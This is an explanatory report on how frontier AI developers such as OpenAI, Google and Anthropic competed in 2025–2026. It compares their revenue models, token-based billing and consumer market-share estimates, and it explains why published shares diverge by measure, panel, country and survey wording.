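# Competition between frontier AI developers, 2025–2026: consumer share, business customers, and the gap between online enthusiasm and use

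## The companies, their products and how they are paid

Frontier AI developers train artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable available. The public knows these companies mainly through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They also sell their models to businesses, which use them to write software, answer customers and process documents. They therefore compete for both the public's daily use and business spending, and a company can lead in the first while trailing in the second.

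### The competitors

Seven companies matter most to the contest as of December 2026.

- OpenAI, of San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. It has no parent business. In August 2026 it was still private, with a valuation of $852 billion and a stock-market listing in prospect, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026).
- Google makes Gemini. Its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising.
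- Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes Claude. It has no parent either, and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026.
- Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside them.
- Microsoft sells its assistant, Copilot, alongside Windows and its Office programs.
- SpaceXAI makes Grok. The company went by the name xAI until July 2026, and Gizmodo (2026) notes that it also owns the social network X. Its parent is Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.
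- DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, runs a free chatbot and publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Some of these rivals are also each other's suppliers and shareholders. Google has invested in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power, and sells Claude alongside Gemini to its own cloud customers, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. A business that picks Claude over Gemini may therefore still be paying Google. Microsoft, an early backer of OpenAI, also offers Claude through its cloud.

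### Models, assistants, APIs and agents

A model, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, is a trained program that takes in text and generates more of it. An assistant is the product that people talk to, an app or website with accounts, saved conversations and uploaded files. The developer can replace the model behind an assistant without the user doing anything.

OpenAI calls its models GPT and its assistant ChatGPT, but Google uses "Gemini" for both, and Anthropic does the same with "Claude". A figure for "Claude's share" might therefore describe how many people open the Claude app or how much work other companies' software sends to Claude models, and those two numbers can be very different.

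Companies can also connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). The software sends text to the developer's servers and gets the model's output back. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, gives the example of a retailer's customer service bot. Shoppers who write to that bot are using Claude, quite possibly without knowing it.

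An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, acting on files and programs. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet and change it, while a chat assistant answers questions about it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork is an agent for office work. Agents and assistants are becoming harder to distinguish because Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat app in September 2026, so that one conversation can start with a simple question and end with a long delegated job.

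All of these products use tokens, the pieces into which software divides text before a model processes it. A token can be a whole word, part of one, or a punctuation mark. In English, 100 tokens make roughly 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Input tokens are what the customer sends, and output tokens are what the model generates. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a request, and these do not appear in the answer. OpenAI bills them as output, so a short reply can cost more than its length suggests. Because models also differ in how they split the same text and in how much they generate, a model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use.

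### The four sources of income

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue for the company: consumer subscriptions, advertising, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs. OpenAI's rivals use some or all of these, in different proportions.

A subscription is a monthly fee that an individual pays regardless of how much they use the product. Anthropic's Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and its Max plans cost $100 or $200 for higher usage limits.

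Advertising brings in revenue from users who pay nothing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI first tested ads on US users of ChatGPT's free and lower-cost tiers and promised always to keep an ad-free plan. OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation and, depending on the user's country and settings, may also use their other activity in ChatGPT. It labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers, and says that they do not influence those answers. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising.

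Business seats work like subscriptions, but an employer buys one for each worker. A standard seat on Claude's Team plan costs $20 a month with annual billing, or $25 without it.

Metered API customers pay for every token, with no flat fee. The rate depends on the model and is higher for output than for input. Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 at half those prices.

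In practice the last two overlap. Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat with a minimum of 20 seats, or $400 a month. That fee covers little more than access, and the company charges for usage separately at API rates, so the number of seats is a poor guide to what such a customer spends.

### One request through two products

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects any postcode that contains a space, and a programmer at the shop wants to fix it.

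She could open the free version of ChatGPT, paste in the relevant code and ask what is wrong. Say the code and question come to 1,000 tokens and the answer to 500. She reads the answer and corrects the code by hand. Neither she nor the shop pays anything. OpenAI pays for the computing and may show her an ad. If the advertiser pays per click, it owes money only if she clicks.

This exchange appears in consumer statistics, but the shop's accounts show no sign of AI. OpenAI counts her account once in its weekly active users, the number of people who used the product at least once that week, whether she asked one question or two hundred. Similarweb, which estimates website and app traffic, compares assistants by website visits and app users in *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity*. Its figures for chatgpt.com should include her session.

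She could instead type the same request into Claude Code, which the shop pays for at API rates. The agent searches the shop's code, opens several files, edits a line and runs the tests. One test fails, so it revises the edit and runs them again. Each step needs at least one call to the model, and each call includes the material gathered so far. If there are 20 calls, averaging 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the total is 600,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At the Opus 5.5 rates, the input costs $2.40 and the output $0.40, or $2.80 in all.

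At those rates, the chat exchange would have cost 1.4 cents, so one person asking one question through an agent has generated 200 times as much billable use. The token counts here are invented, and Anthropic's discount for input reused between calls would shrink the bill, perhaps by a lot, but most agent work would still cost more than a chat exchange. Sacra points out more generally that spending can grow with the number, length and complexity of delegated tasks even when the number of users does not.

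The records differ too. Anthropic logs the tokens against the shop's account and bills the shop. The programmer can run Claude Code in her own terminal without visiting claude.ai, so a tracker of website visits would miss her. Ramp, a US company whose software handles other firms' cards and bills, might record the payment. It publishes an index of how many of its customers buy AI products. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the index counts any business that paid anything for AI that month. If the shop uses Ramp, it counts as one adopter, and it would still count as one if it had spent $2.8 million. If she had stayed with free ChatGPT, Ramp would have recorded nothing, although the shop would have been using AI for the same job.

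Payment records and user counts can both miss use of a developer's models. If a firm buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, it pays Amazon, so a tracker that looks for Anthropic's name on the bill can miss the purchase. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, so a programmer who works in Cursor all day may rely on Moonshot's work without being counted among the users of Moonshot's chatbot.

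Consumer counts seem to miss most of Anthropic's business. Metered use brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%, according to figures Sacra takes from the company's share prospectus. The split is by how customers pay, so subscriptions can include employers' seats, and metered use may include individuals who pay for extra usage. But revenue is also concentrated among large customers, which supports the same reading. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that more than 11,900 organisations and heavy individual users each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Sacra reports that they supplied 74% of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

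### Chronology, 2025–2026

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A week later its free app stood first in Apple's US download chart.
- February 2025: Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview.
- March 2025: xAI bought X.
- April 2025: OpenAI released Codex CLI, a coding agent for the command line, and followed it in May with one that runs in the cloud. Meta launched Meta AI as a separate app.
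- August 2025: OpenAI released GPT-5.
- September 2025: Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion.
- October 2025: OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.
- November 2025: Google released Gemini 3.
- January 2026: Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, as O'Brien (2026) reported.
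- February 2026: Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl, pledging to keep Claude ad-free after OpenAI's move into advertising. It also raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.
- May 2026: OpenAI opened a self-service system for buying ChatGPT ads. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.
- 1 June 2026: Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. SpaceX went public the same month.
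- 6 July 2026: xAI became SpaceXAI.
- August 2026: The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users. On 31 August OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.
- September 2026: Anthropic began merging Cowork with the Claude chat app.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic made its plans public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It added third-quarter results on 2 November.
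- November 2026: Anthropic listed on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT.

By OpenAI's count, more than 1 billion people used ChatGPT each week in August 2026. Google's milestone that month was a monthly figure, which is easier to reach, and Claude was a distant third behind both in web visits, according to Similarweb's data. Yet Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the number of business customers in Ramp's data. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. OpenAI, which also depends on selling AI, had lower revenue despite having far more users. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta take in more than Anthropic, but mostly from other products.

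## Consumer market share and what it counts

ChatGPT leads nearly every public count of consumer use, but published estimates of its share in 2026 range from 46% to 81%, mostly because they count different things. A market share divides one assistant's users, visits or minutes by the total for a chosen set of assistants, in one place and over one period. Changing the measure, the set of assistants, the place or the period can change the share even if people use the assistants exactly as before.

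The lowest of the three best-known estimates comes from Sensor Tower, which tracks app and website use. It put ChatGPT at 46.4% of the world market at the end of May 2026, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, according to Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026). Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) describes the measure behind these shares, True Audience, as unique users across mobile app and web.

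The marketing firm Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of website visits instead. It puts ChatGPT at 56.6% of worldwide visits to seven assistants in October 2026, Gemini at 24.7% and Claude at 11.7%. The other four assistants are DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

Graphite, an agency that helps companies appear in search results and chatbot answers, also starts from Similarweb's data but adds sessions in mobile apps. It estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six assistants in September 2026 and that no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The report's totals, 61.35 billion sessions for ChatGPT and 76 billion for all six, give 80.7%, but rounding can explain the difference. For example, a total of 75.6 billion rounds to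 76 billion and puts ChatGPT just above 81%.

### A toy case

Suppose 100 people each open ChatGPT ten times a day. Sixty of them also open Gemini once a day, and nobody uses anything else.

In this group of 100 people, ChatGPT's reach is 100% and Gemini's is 60%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some people use both. To get shares that add up to 100%, an analyst can divide each assistant's users by the combined total of 160, in which people who use both are counted twice. ChatGPT's share is then 100/160, or 62.5%. ChatGPT has 1,000 sessions and Gemini has 60, so ChatGPT's share of sessions is 1,000/1,060, or 94.3%.

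Suppose the other 40 people also start opening Gemini once a day, while all 100 still open ChatGPT ten times a day. ChatGPT's share of summed users drops to 50%, and a headline could truthfully report a fall of 12.5 points. Its share of sessions drops to 90.9%.

Market share also depends on the period over which users are counted. If the original 60 Gemini users opened it once a month instead of once a day, a monthly count would still include all 60, and ChatGPT's share of summed users would stay at 62.5%. But only two of them would open Gemini on an average day, so a daily count would put ChatGPT's share at 100/102, or 98%.

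### From 46% to 81%

Sensor Tower seems to calculate its denominator the same way as the 160 in the toy case. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) puts the monthly user counts behind the shares at more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each count by its share gives about 2.4 billion.

If the 2.4 billion users were all different people, more than half of all AI users would not use ChatGPT. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* put that share at roughly one in five in late 2025, and it is unlikely to have more than doubled by May. If ChatGPT still reached four in five AI users, its 1.1 billion users would imply about 1.4 billion people in total, each using an average of 1.7 assistants. This is a rough guess, since the two sources may define users differently, but it indicates how much double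 counting the 2.4 billion could include.

Sensor Tower says True Audience deduplicates a product's users across web and app, so someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop counts once. But someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude would still count once for each. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* reports that people with the ChatGPT app are 2.37 times more likely than the general population to use Claude.

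Similarweb's September 2026 data allow a cleaner comparison because the counts of visitors and visits both come from the same source and month. Total visits equal the number of visitors multiplied by the average visits per visitor.

| Websites only, September 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique visitors | 492.6M | 313.1M | 119.0M |
| Visits per visitor | 12.0 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
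| Visits | 5.91B | 2.63B | 1.01B |
| Share of the three's summed visitors | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| Share of the three's visits | 62% | 28% | 11% |

ChatGPT's share is nine points higher in the last row than in the one before it because its visitors come back more often. Across all seven assistants in Momentic's data, it has 48% of summed visitors and 57% of visits. The 48% is close to Sensor Tower's 46.4%, even though the two firms use different panels, months and lists of assistants. So most of the gap between 46% and 57% seems to come from counting visits instead of people.

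Apps account for most of the remaining gap to 81%. Subtracting ChatGPT's 5.9 billion web visits from Graphite's figure of 61.35 billion leaves about 55 billion app sessions, or 90% of the total. The same subtraction for the five rivals leaves roughly 10 billion, or 70%. ChatGPT therefore has around 58% of web visits among the six but about 84% of app sessions. Across all six, app sessions outnumber web visits by more than six to one.

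One reason for the imbalance is that people open apps very often. Sensor Tower estimates that the ChatGPT app passed 1 billion monthly users in May 2026. If the number was similar in September, the average app user opened it about 55 times that month, while the average web visitor made 12 visits. The definitions may also inflate the difference. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, an earlier study with data to the end of 2025, explains that a web visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, while an app session is a period of actual use with no fixed inactivity limit. Someone who checks an answer three times in 20 minutes may produce one visit on a laptop but three sessions on a phone.

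ChatGPT's share is larger when measured by time than by users. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), Sensor Tower's blog post about its report, reports about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the May user counts gives ChatGPT 71% of the three assistants' minutes, compared with 55% of their summed users. This calculation assumes that the minutes and user counts cover the same people, which may not be exactly true.

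Claude ranks third in users and web visits, but people spent less time in its app than in DeepSeek's in the first quarter of 2026, partly because so much of Claude's use happens on the web. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps that quarter, according to Sensor Tower.

Momentic includes only general-purpose assistants that have their own website and more than roughly 50 million monthly visits. This excludes Meta AI, which people mostly use inside Meta's other apps. Momentic also leaves out the large Chinese-language assistants Doubao, Ernie and Qwen. Adding any of these assistants would lower all seven published shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Apptopia, another app tracker, gave Grok 15.2% of the chatbot app market in early 2026, compared with 3.5% of the web visits Momentic counted in January.

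### Referrals

Statcounter, a web analytics company, publishes a chart that it also calls AI chatbot market share. ChatGPT's share on that chart was 80.48% in September 2026 and 51.58% in October. In Momentic's data, ChatGPT's share of web visits changed by less than one percentage point between those months.

The chart measures how often chatbots send people to other websites. Statcounter (2026) collects its data from more than 1 million sites that carry its tracking code. When a ChatGPT user clicks a link to one of those sites, the browser normally passes along where the click came from, and Statcounter counts a referral. Using ChatGPT without clicking a link, for example to draft letters all day, is not counted. Statcounter also cannot count referrals from Grok, which does not pass on where clicks come from.

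In October 2026, Perplexity had 15.04% of Statcounter's referrals but 0.8% of web visits, while Claude had 2.3% of referrals but 11.7% of visits. The rankings differ because Perplexity is a search product that fills its answers with links, while people use Claude more for writing and code.

Referral share also changed much less than use did. Between October 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 73.1% to 54.7%, while its share of referrals fell only from 81.35% to 76.85%.

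The cause of the October 2026 fall in ChatGPT's share is less clear. If every other chatbot's referrals had stayed level, ChatGPT's would have had to fall by about 74% to produce the new share. Search Engine Land reported an earlier drop in November 2025, when ChatGPT's referrals to a group of sites fell from 448,412 to 213,345 while other platforms held steady. The traffic recovered in December. Search Engine Land suspected a change to the model, since small product changes had affected such traffic before. The October fall was larger, so rivals may have begun sending more clicks at the same time, or Statcounter may have changed how it counts. Nothing in the visit data suggests that people left ChatGPT that month.

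### How outsiders estimate use

Only OpenAI knows how many people open ChatGPT. Similarweb and Sensor Tower estimate the number from panels, which are groups of people who let software record the websites they visit or the apps they open.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows the method. A country has 50 million people online, and a firm has a panel of 10,000 of them. In one month, 1,200 panellists, or 12%, visit chatgpt.com, which suggests 6 million visitors nationally. But half of the panel is under 35, compared with 30% of the country, and young people use chatbots more. Suppose 18% of the younger panellists visited and 6% of the older ones. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 6%, or 9.6%, which lowers the estimate to 4.8 million.

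Weighting can correct for age only if the firm knows its panellists' ages, and it can't correct for differences nobody has measured. For example, panellists may be keener on software than other people their age. People whose employers control their computers probably can't install tracking software, so a panel may miss some use at work.

Sensor Tower publishes its own apps and collects data from people in exchange for letting them use the apps. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that the company says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide. Similarweb uses a model to produce estimates from a panel of millions of internet users, traffic data that some websites share directly, and public information. Momentic warns that such estimates have error bands, change with later revisions, and can include automated traffic. A one-point difference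 between two assistants, or between two months, may therefore mean little.

The best outside check comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its paper *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses Similarweb data to estimate the share of the population that visits ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, counting each person once even if they use more than one. Across countries in the Global Partnership on AI, a group that includes India, Brazil and the United States but not China, average use rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026.

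The team then compared its results by country with two other sources. The correlation was 0.63 with a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and 0.78 with estimates from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between countries that the two measures have in common, about 40% for Eurostat and 61% for Microsoft.

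The OECD team found that 27% of people used a chatbot in the last quarter of 2025, close to Microsoft's 30% and the Eurostat survey's figure of just under 33%. The team expected its estimate to be the lowest. Its measure averages monthly visitors and leaves out people who use only the apps. Eurostat counts anyone aged 16 to 74 who used generative AI even once in three months, and some respondents may have had Google's AI summaries in mind.

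These results support the estimates of total market size reasonably well. They are much weaker evidence for the split between assistants, because a panel with too many Gemini users and too few ChatGPT users could still get the total right. Microsoft's estimates are also a weaker test than their higher correlation suggests, because Microsoft has to assume market shares to scale up from its own data.

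Graphite ran two further checks on Similarweb's data. It compared Similarweb's monthly figures for eight websites with the owners' own records of clicks from Google, and found a median correlation of 0.83 worldwide, with a range of 0.47 to 0.99 across sites. This comparison covers search traffic to ordinary websites, so it is only indirect evidence about the chatbot figures. Graphite also added up Similarweb's counts of ChatGPT users for September 2025, which were 133 million a week on Android, 310 million a week on iPhones and 459 million a month on the web. The total of 902 million was near the 800 million weekly users OpenAI announced in October. But the sum mixes weekly with monthly users and can count one person three times, so it can only confirm the rough scale.

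Graphite had no independent data on app sessions, which weakens the 81% estimate because apps make up most of it. Graphite's chief executive, who wrote the study, discloses in it that he has a financial interest in arguing that AI and search are large and growing. That gives him a reason to prefer a high total, but not obviously a reason to favour ChatGPT over its rivals.

### The record from February 2025 to October 2026

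Web visits give the longest consistent series. The table has each assistant's percentage of the seven assistants' worldwide visits, from Momentic.

| | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5 | 79.0 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 56.6 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
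| DeepSeek | 12.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Perplexity | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

ChatGPT's share stayed at 78% to 79% until August 2025, then fell for nine months to a low of 53.7% in May 2026. It rose to 57.4% by September, then slipped to 56.6%. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* shows nearly the same decline, from about 76% in June 2025 to roughly 53% in May 2026. Both sets of figures come from Similarweb's data, but their starting values differ by two or three percentage points, perhaps because they cover different lists of assistants.

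Gemini's visits rose steadily from about 1.2 billion in October 2025 to 2.9 billion in May 2026, helped by its place in Google's other products. Its share peaked at 28.6% in June. By October 2026, its visits had fallen to 2.64 billion and its share to 24.7%.

Monthly visits to Claude more than doubled from 290 million in February 2026 to 614 million in March, and reached 824 million in April. They stayed between 947 million and 1.01 billion from May to September, then rose 24% in October to 1.25 billion.

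DeepSeek's 12.1% share in February 2025 came from the burst of attention around its launch. It lost about half of that share by May, and since August 2025 it has stayed between 3.2% and 4.3%.

Other measures also show ChatGPT's share falling, but by different amounts. Its share of users first fell below half in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower. Graphite put it at 89.4% of sessions in the last quarter of 2025, so the later figure of about 81% implies a drop of eight points, though adding DeepSeek to the assistants counted may account for part of that. Graphite's totals are harder to reconcile. Its earlier study put all assistants at 45 billion monthly sessions in late 2025, but the reported growth of 37% to 76 billion implies about 55 billion in September 2025. The addition of DeepSeek's app and revisions to Similarweb's estimates may each explain some of the gap.

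Small changes in the monthly series can reflect the length of the month. The seven assistants' combined visits rose 3.6% from September to October 2026, but October has one more day, and average daily visits rose by only about 0.3%. Momentic presents the monthly increase as a return to growth after six flat months. ChatGPT's monthly total rose by 2%, while its daily average fell by about 1%. Claude's daily average still rose by about 20%, so the extra day accounts for little of its increase.

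Moving a service to a new web address can also make its traffic appear to change when it hasn't. In September 2026 Microsoft began moving Copilot from copilot.microsoft.com to copilot.com. Visits to the old address fell by 52% in October, but total visits to the two addresses were level at about 80 million.

Copilot also appeared to surge in the US that spring, from 21.5 million visits in February to between 40 and 48 million a month from March to June. About two-thirds of those visits ended after a single page. Momentic thinks another Microsoft product was probably sending people to the site, which would make the surge a poor sign of demand.

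### Losing share without losing users

ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by 16.5 percentage points between October 2025 and October 2026, but its monthly visits fell by only 2%, from 6.17 billion to 6.05 billion. They stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion in every month from July 2025. Its rivals' combined monthly visits doubled over the year, from 2.26 billion to 4.63 billion. If they had not grown, ChatGPT's share would have fallen by less than half a point.

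So ChatGPT's share fell almost entirely because other assistants grew. It is unclear from these figures whether that growth came at ChatGPT's expense. Some of the rivals' new visits may have come from people who would otherwise have opened ChatGPT more often, in which case ChatGPT missed out on growth.

The recovery in ChatGPT's share after May 2026 had more mixed causes. Momentic attributes it to shrinking rivals, and all of them except Claude did shrink. But ChatGPT also gained about 360 million monthly visits between May and September. If its rivals' visits had stayed the same, that gain would have raised its share by about 1.5 points, out of a total recovery of 3.7 points.

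An assistant's share can fall even when its use does not. DeepSeek had 5% more visits in October 2026 than a year earlier, but its share fell from 4.2% to 3.5%. Grok's share also fell, although its visits were level. Perplexity did lose use on the web, with visits down 60%. But web visits leave out app use, and Perplexity is the only one of the seven assistants with more app users than web users in the US.

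The companies' own user counts rose throughout. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026, a 50% increase in a year when its website traffic barely changed. Alphabet reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app on 22 July 2026. Anthropic has not published a current figure, and Momentic found none for DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity or the Copilot web app.

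OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google reports 950 million monthly users for Gemini. A monthly count includes people who use a product less than once a week, so ChatGPT's lead would be wider if both companies counted monthly users.

Each company also decides what counts as a user, and outsiders can't audit the result. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May, almost 300 million fewer than Alphabet reported in July. Gemini's web visits fell between those two months, so rapid growth seems unlikely to explain the difference. Google may count some kinds of use that Sensor Tower misses, or Sensor Tower's panel may include too few Gemini users.

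ChatGPT gained many users without more web visits. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* suggests that use moved from the web to apps, and reports that people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* gives consistent figures for the US, where ChatGPT's monthly app users grew by 87% in a year. Gemini's grew by 31% and Claude's by 349%, from a much smaller base.

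The explanation is less complete worldwide, because Graphite's estimates include apps and still show ChatGPT's sessions largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, with growth resuming only in July. If both OpenAI and Graphite are right, the average user opened ChatGPT less often by mid-2026 than in mid-2025, perhaps because newer users were more casual. Otherwise, one of the two series is inaccurate. Nobody outside Similarweb seems to have checked the app data behind Graphite's estimates.

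### Differences between countries

A worldwide share is an average over quite different national markets. The table gives percentages of the seven assistants' web visits, for October 2026 in the United States and September 2026 elsewhere.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.9 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 68.2 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| Australia | 66.6 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 0.8 |
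| Brazil | 65.1 | 26.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| India | 64.1 | 20.2 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| Germany | 62.6 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Japan | 55.6 | 35.5 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Vietnam | 46.8 | 43.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Italy | 43.5 | 44.8 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Russia | 43.6 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 32.1 |
| China | 17.7 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 73.2 |

ChatGPT leads in the United States and in 16 of the 18 other countries that Momentic covers. The exceptions are Italy, where Gemini is ahead by 1.3 points, and China, where DeepSeek leads. The Chinese figures are a poor guide to the market there, because Doubao and other domestic assistants outside the set of seven are larger.

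The contest for second place varies more by country. Gemini has over a third of visits in Japan, Indonesia, Vietnam, Mexico, Turkey and Italy, but less than a fifth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Claude is ahead of Gemini in Australia and close behind it in Britain and the United States. Gemini's lead over Claude in the United States shrank from 76 million visits in September to 33 million in October.

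Claude looks stronger in an American ranking than in a global one. The US supplies 23.7% of Claude's visits but only 12.0% of visits to Gemini, whose use is the most widely spread of the seven. Sensor Tower's user counts show a similar pattern. Huang reports that Claude's US share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May 2026, when its worldwide share was 10.3%.

Whether ChatGPT's share is higher in the United States or worldwide depends on what is counted. Its share of web visits, which Momentic measures, is higher in the United States. Its share of daily app users is lower there, at 42% compared with 57% worldwide, according to Apptopia figures in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Those figures date from a time when Claude had only 4% of US daily app users. Both findings could be right, because Momentic counts visits to websites and Apptopia counts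 people using apps.

These percentages don't measure how many people in a country use chatbots at all. By the OECD team's measure, the proportion of Singapore's population using ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on the web rose from 36% to 63% during 2025, while the average across the countries studied was 28% in January 2026. Use varied even more by age than by country. Over half of people aged 25 to 34 used one of the three in February 2026, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were catching up, though, with those aged 35 and over making up 48% of visitors, up from 38% two years before.

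## Knowing a chatbot's name and using it

Trackers record what devices do. To learn whether people have heard of an assistant, or which one they like best, researchers have to ask them. A survey question can be about any of five things:

- having heard of a product
- having tried it at least once
- using it weekly
- using it daily
- naming it as the first choice.

The percentages for one product should fall from the top of this list to daily use, because each group is part of the one before it. First choice works differently because each person has only one, so the products' shares can't add up to more than 100%. Someone's favourite may also be an assistant they open once a month.

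### Use by product and age

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. It found that 87% had heard at least a little about chatbots, 49% used them, and 24% used them daily. Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%), but more men used them daily (27%, compared with 20% of women).

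The table, from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), shows the percentage of each age group who "ever use" each product. That wording falls somewhere between having tried a product and using it weekly.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44 | 24 | 17 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 18–29 | 61 | 30 | 17 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
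| 30–49 | 55 | 34 | 22 | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| 50–64 | 37 | 20 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 65 and over | 19 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Pew Research Center asked all respondents about ChatGPT but only half of them about each of the other chatbots (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). The gap between Grok and Claude is therefore barely larger than the sampling error.

Lower awareness among older people explains only part of the age gap in chatbot use. Of those aged 65 and over, 70% had heard at least a little about chatbots and 23% used one, so about a third of those who had heard of chatbots used them. Among people under 30, that share was more than two-thirds. If the oldest group became as aware of chatbots as the youngest, and a third of those who had heard of them still used one, use in the oldest group would rise only to about 31%.

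### What people get wrong about their own use

Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 US adults in early March which AI services they had used in the past week. ChatGPT was the most used (31%), followed by Gemini (21%), Copilot (11%), Meta AI (8%), Grok (5%), Claude (3%), Perplexity (2%) and DeepSeek (1%).

Some of these assistants also appear inside other products, so the March wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) included a follow-up question about how people had reached them. Only 39% of the Gemini users who answered it had opened Gemini's own site or app and typed a question, while 47% had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results and 32% had used Gemini in a product such as Gmail. People could choose more than one answer.

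Applying the 39% to everyone who named Gemini suggests that about 8% of US adults had opened Gemini itself that week. The same calculation lowers Copilot from 11% to about 5% and Meta AI from 8% to about 2%. People had some reason to count search summaries as Gemini, since Google uses Gemini models to write them, but counting them this way makes the 21% a broader measure than ChatGPT's 31%.

Far more people seem to make the opposite mistake, reading Gemini's output without knowing it. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries in search results, and Google is by far the largest search engine. In Ipsos's survey, only about 10% of adults both named Gemini and said they had seen it in a Google summary, though the two surveys' questions covered different periods.

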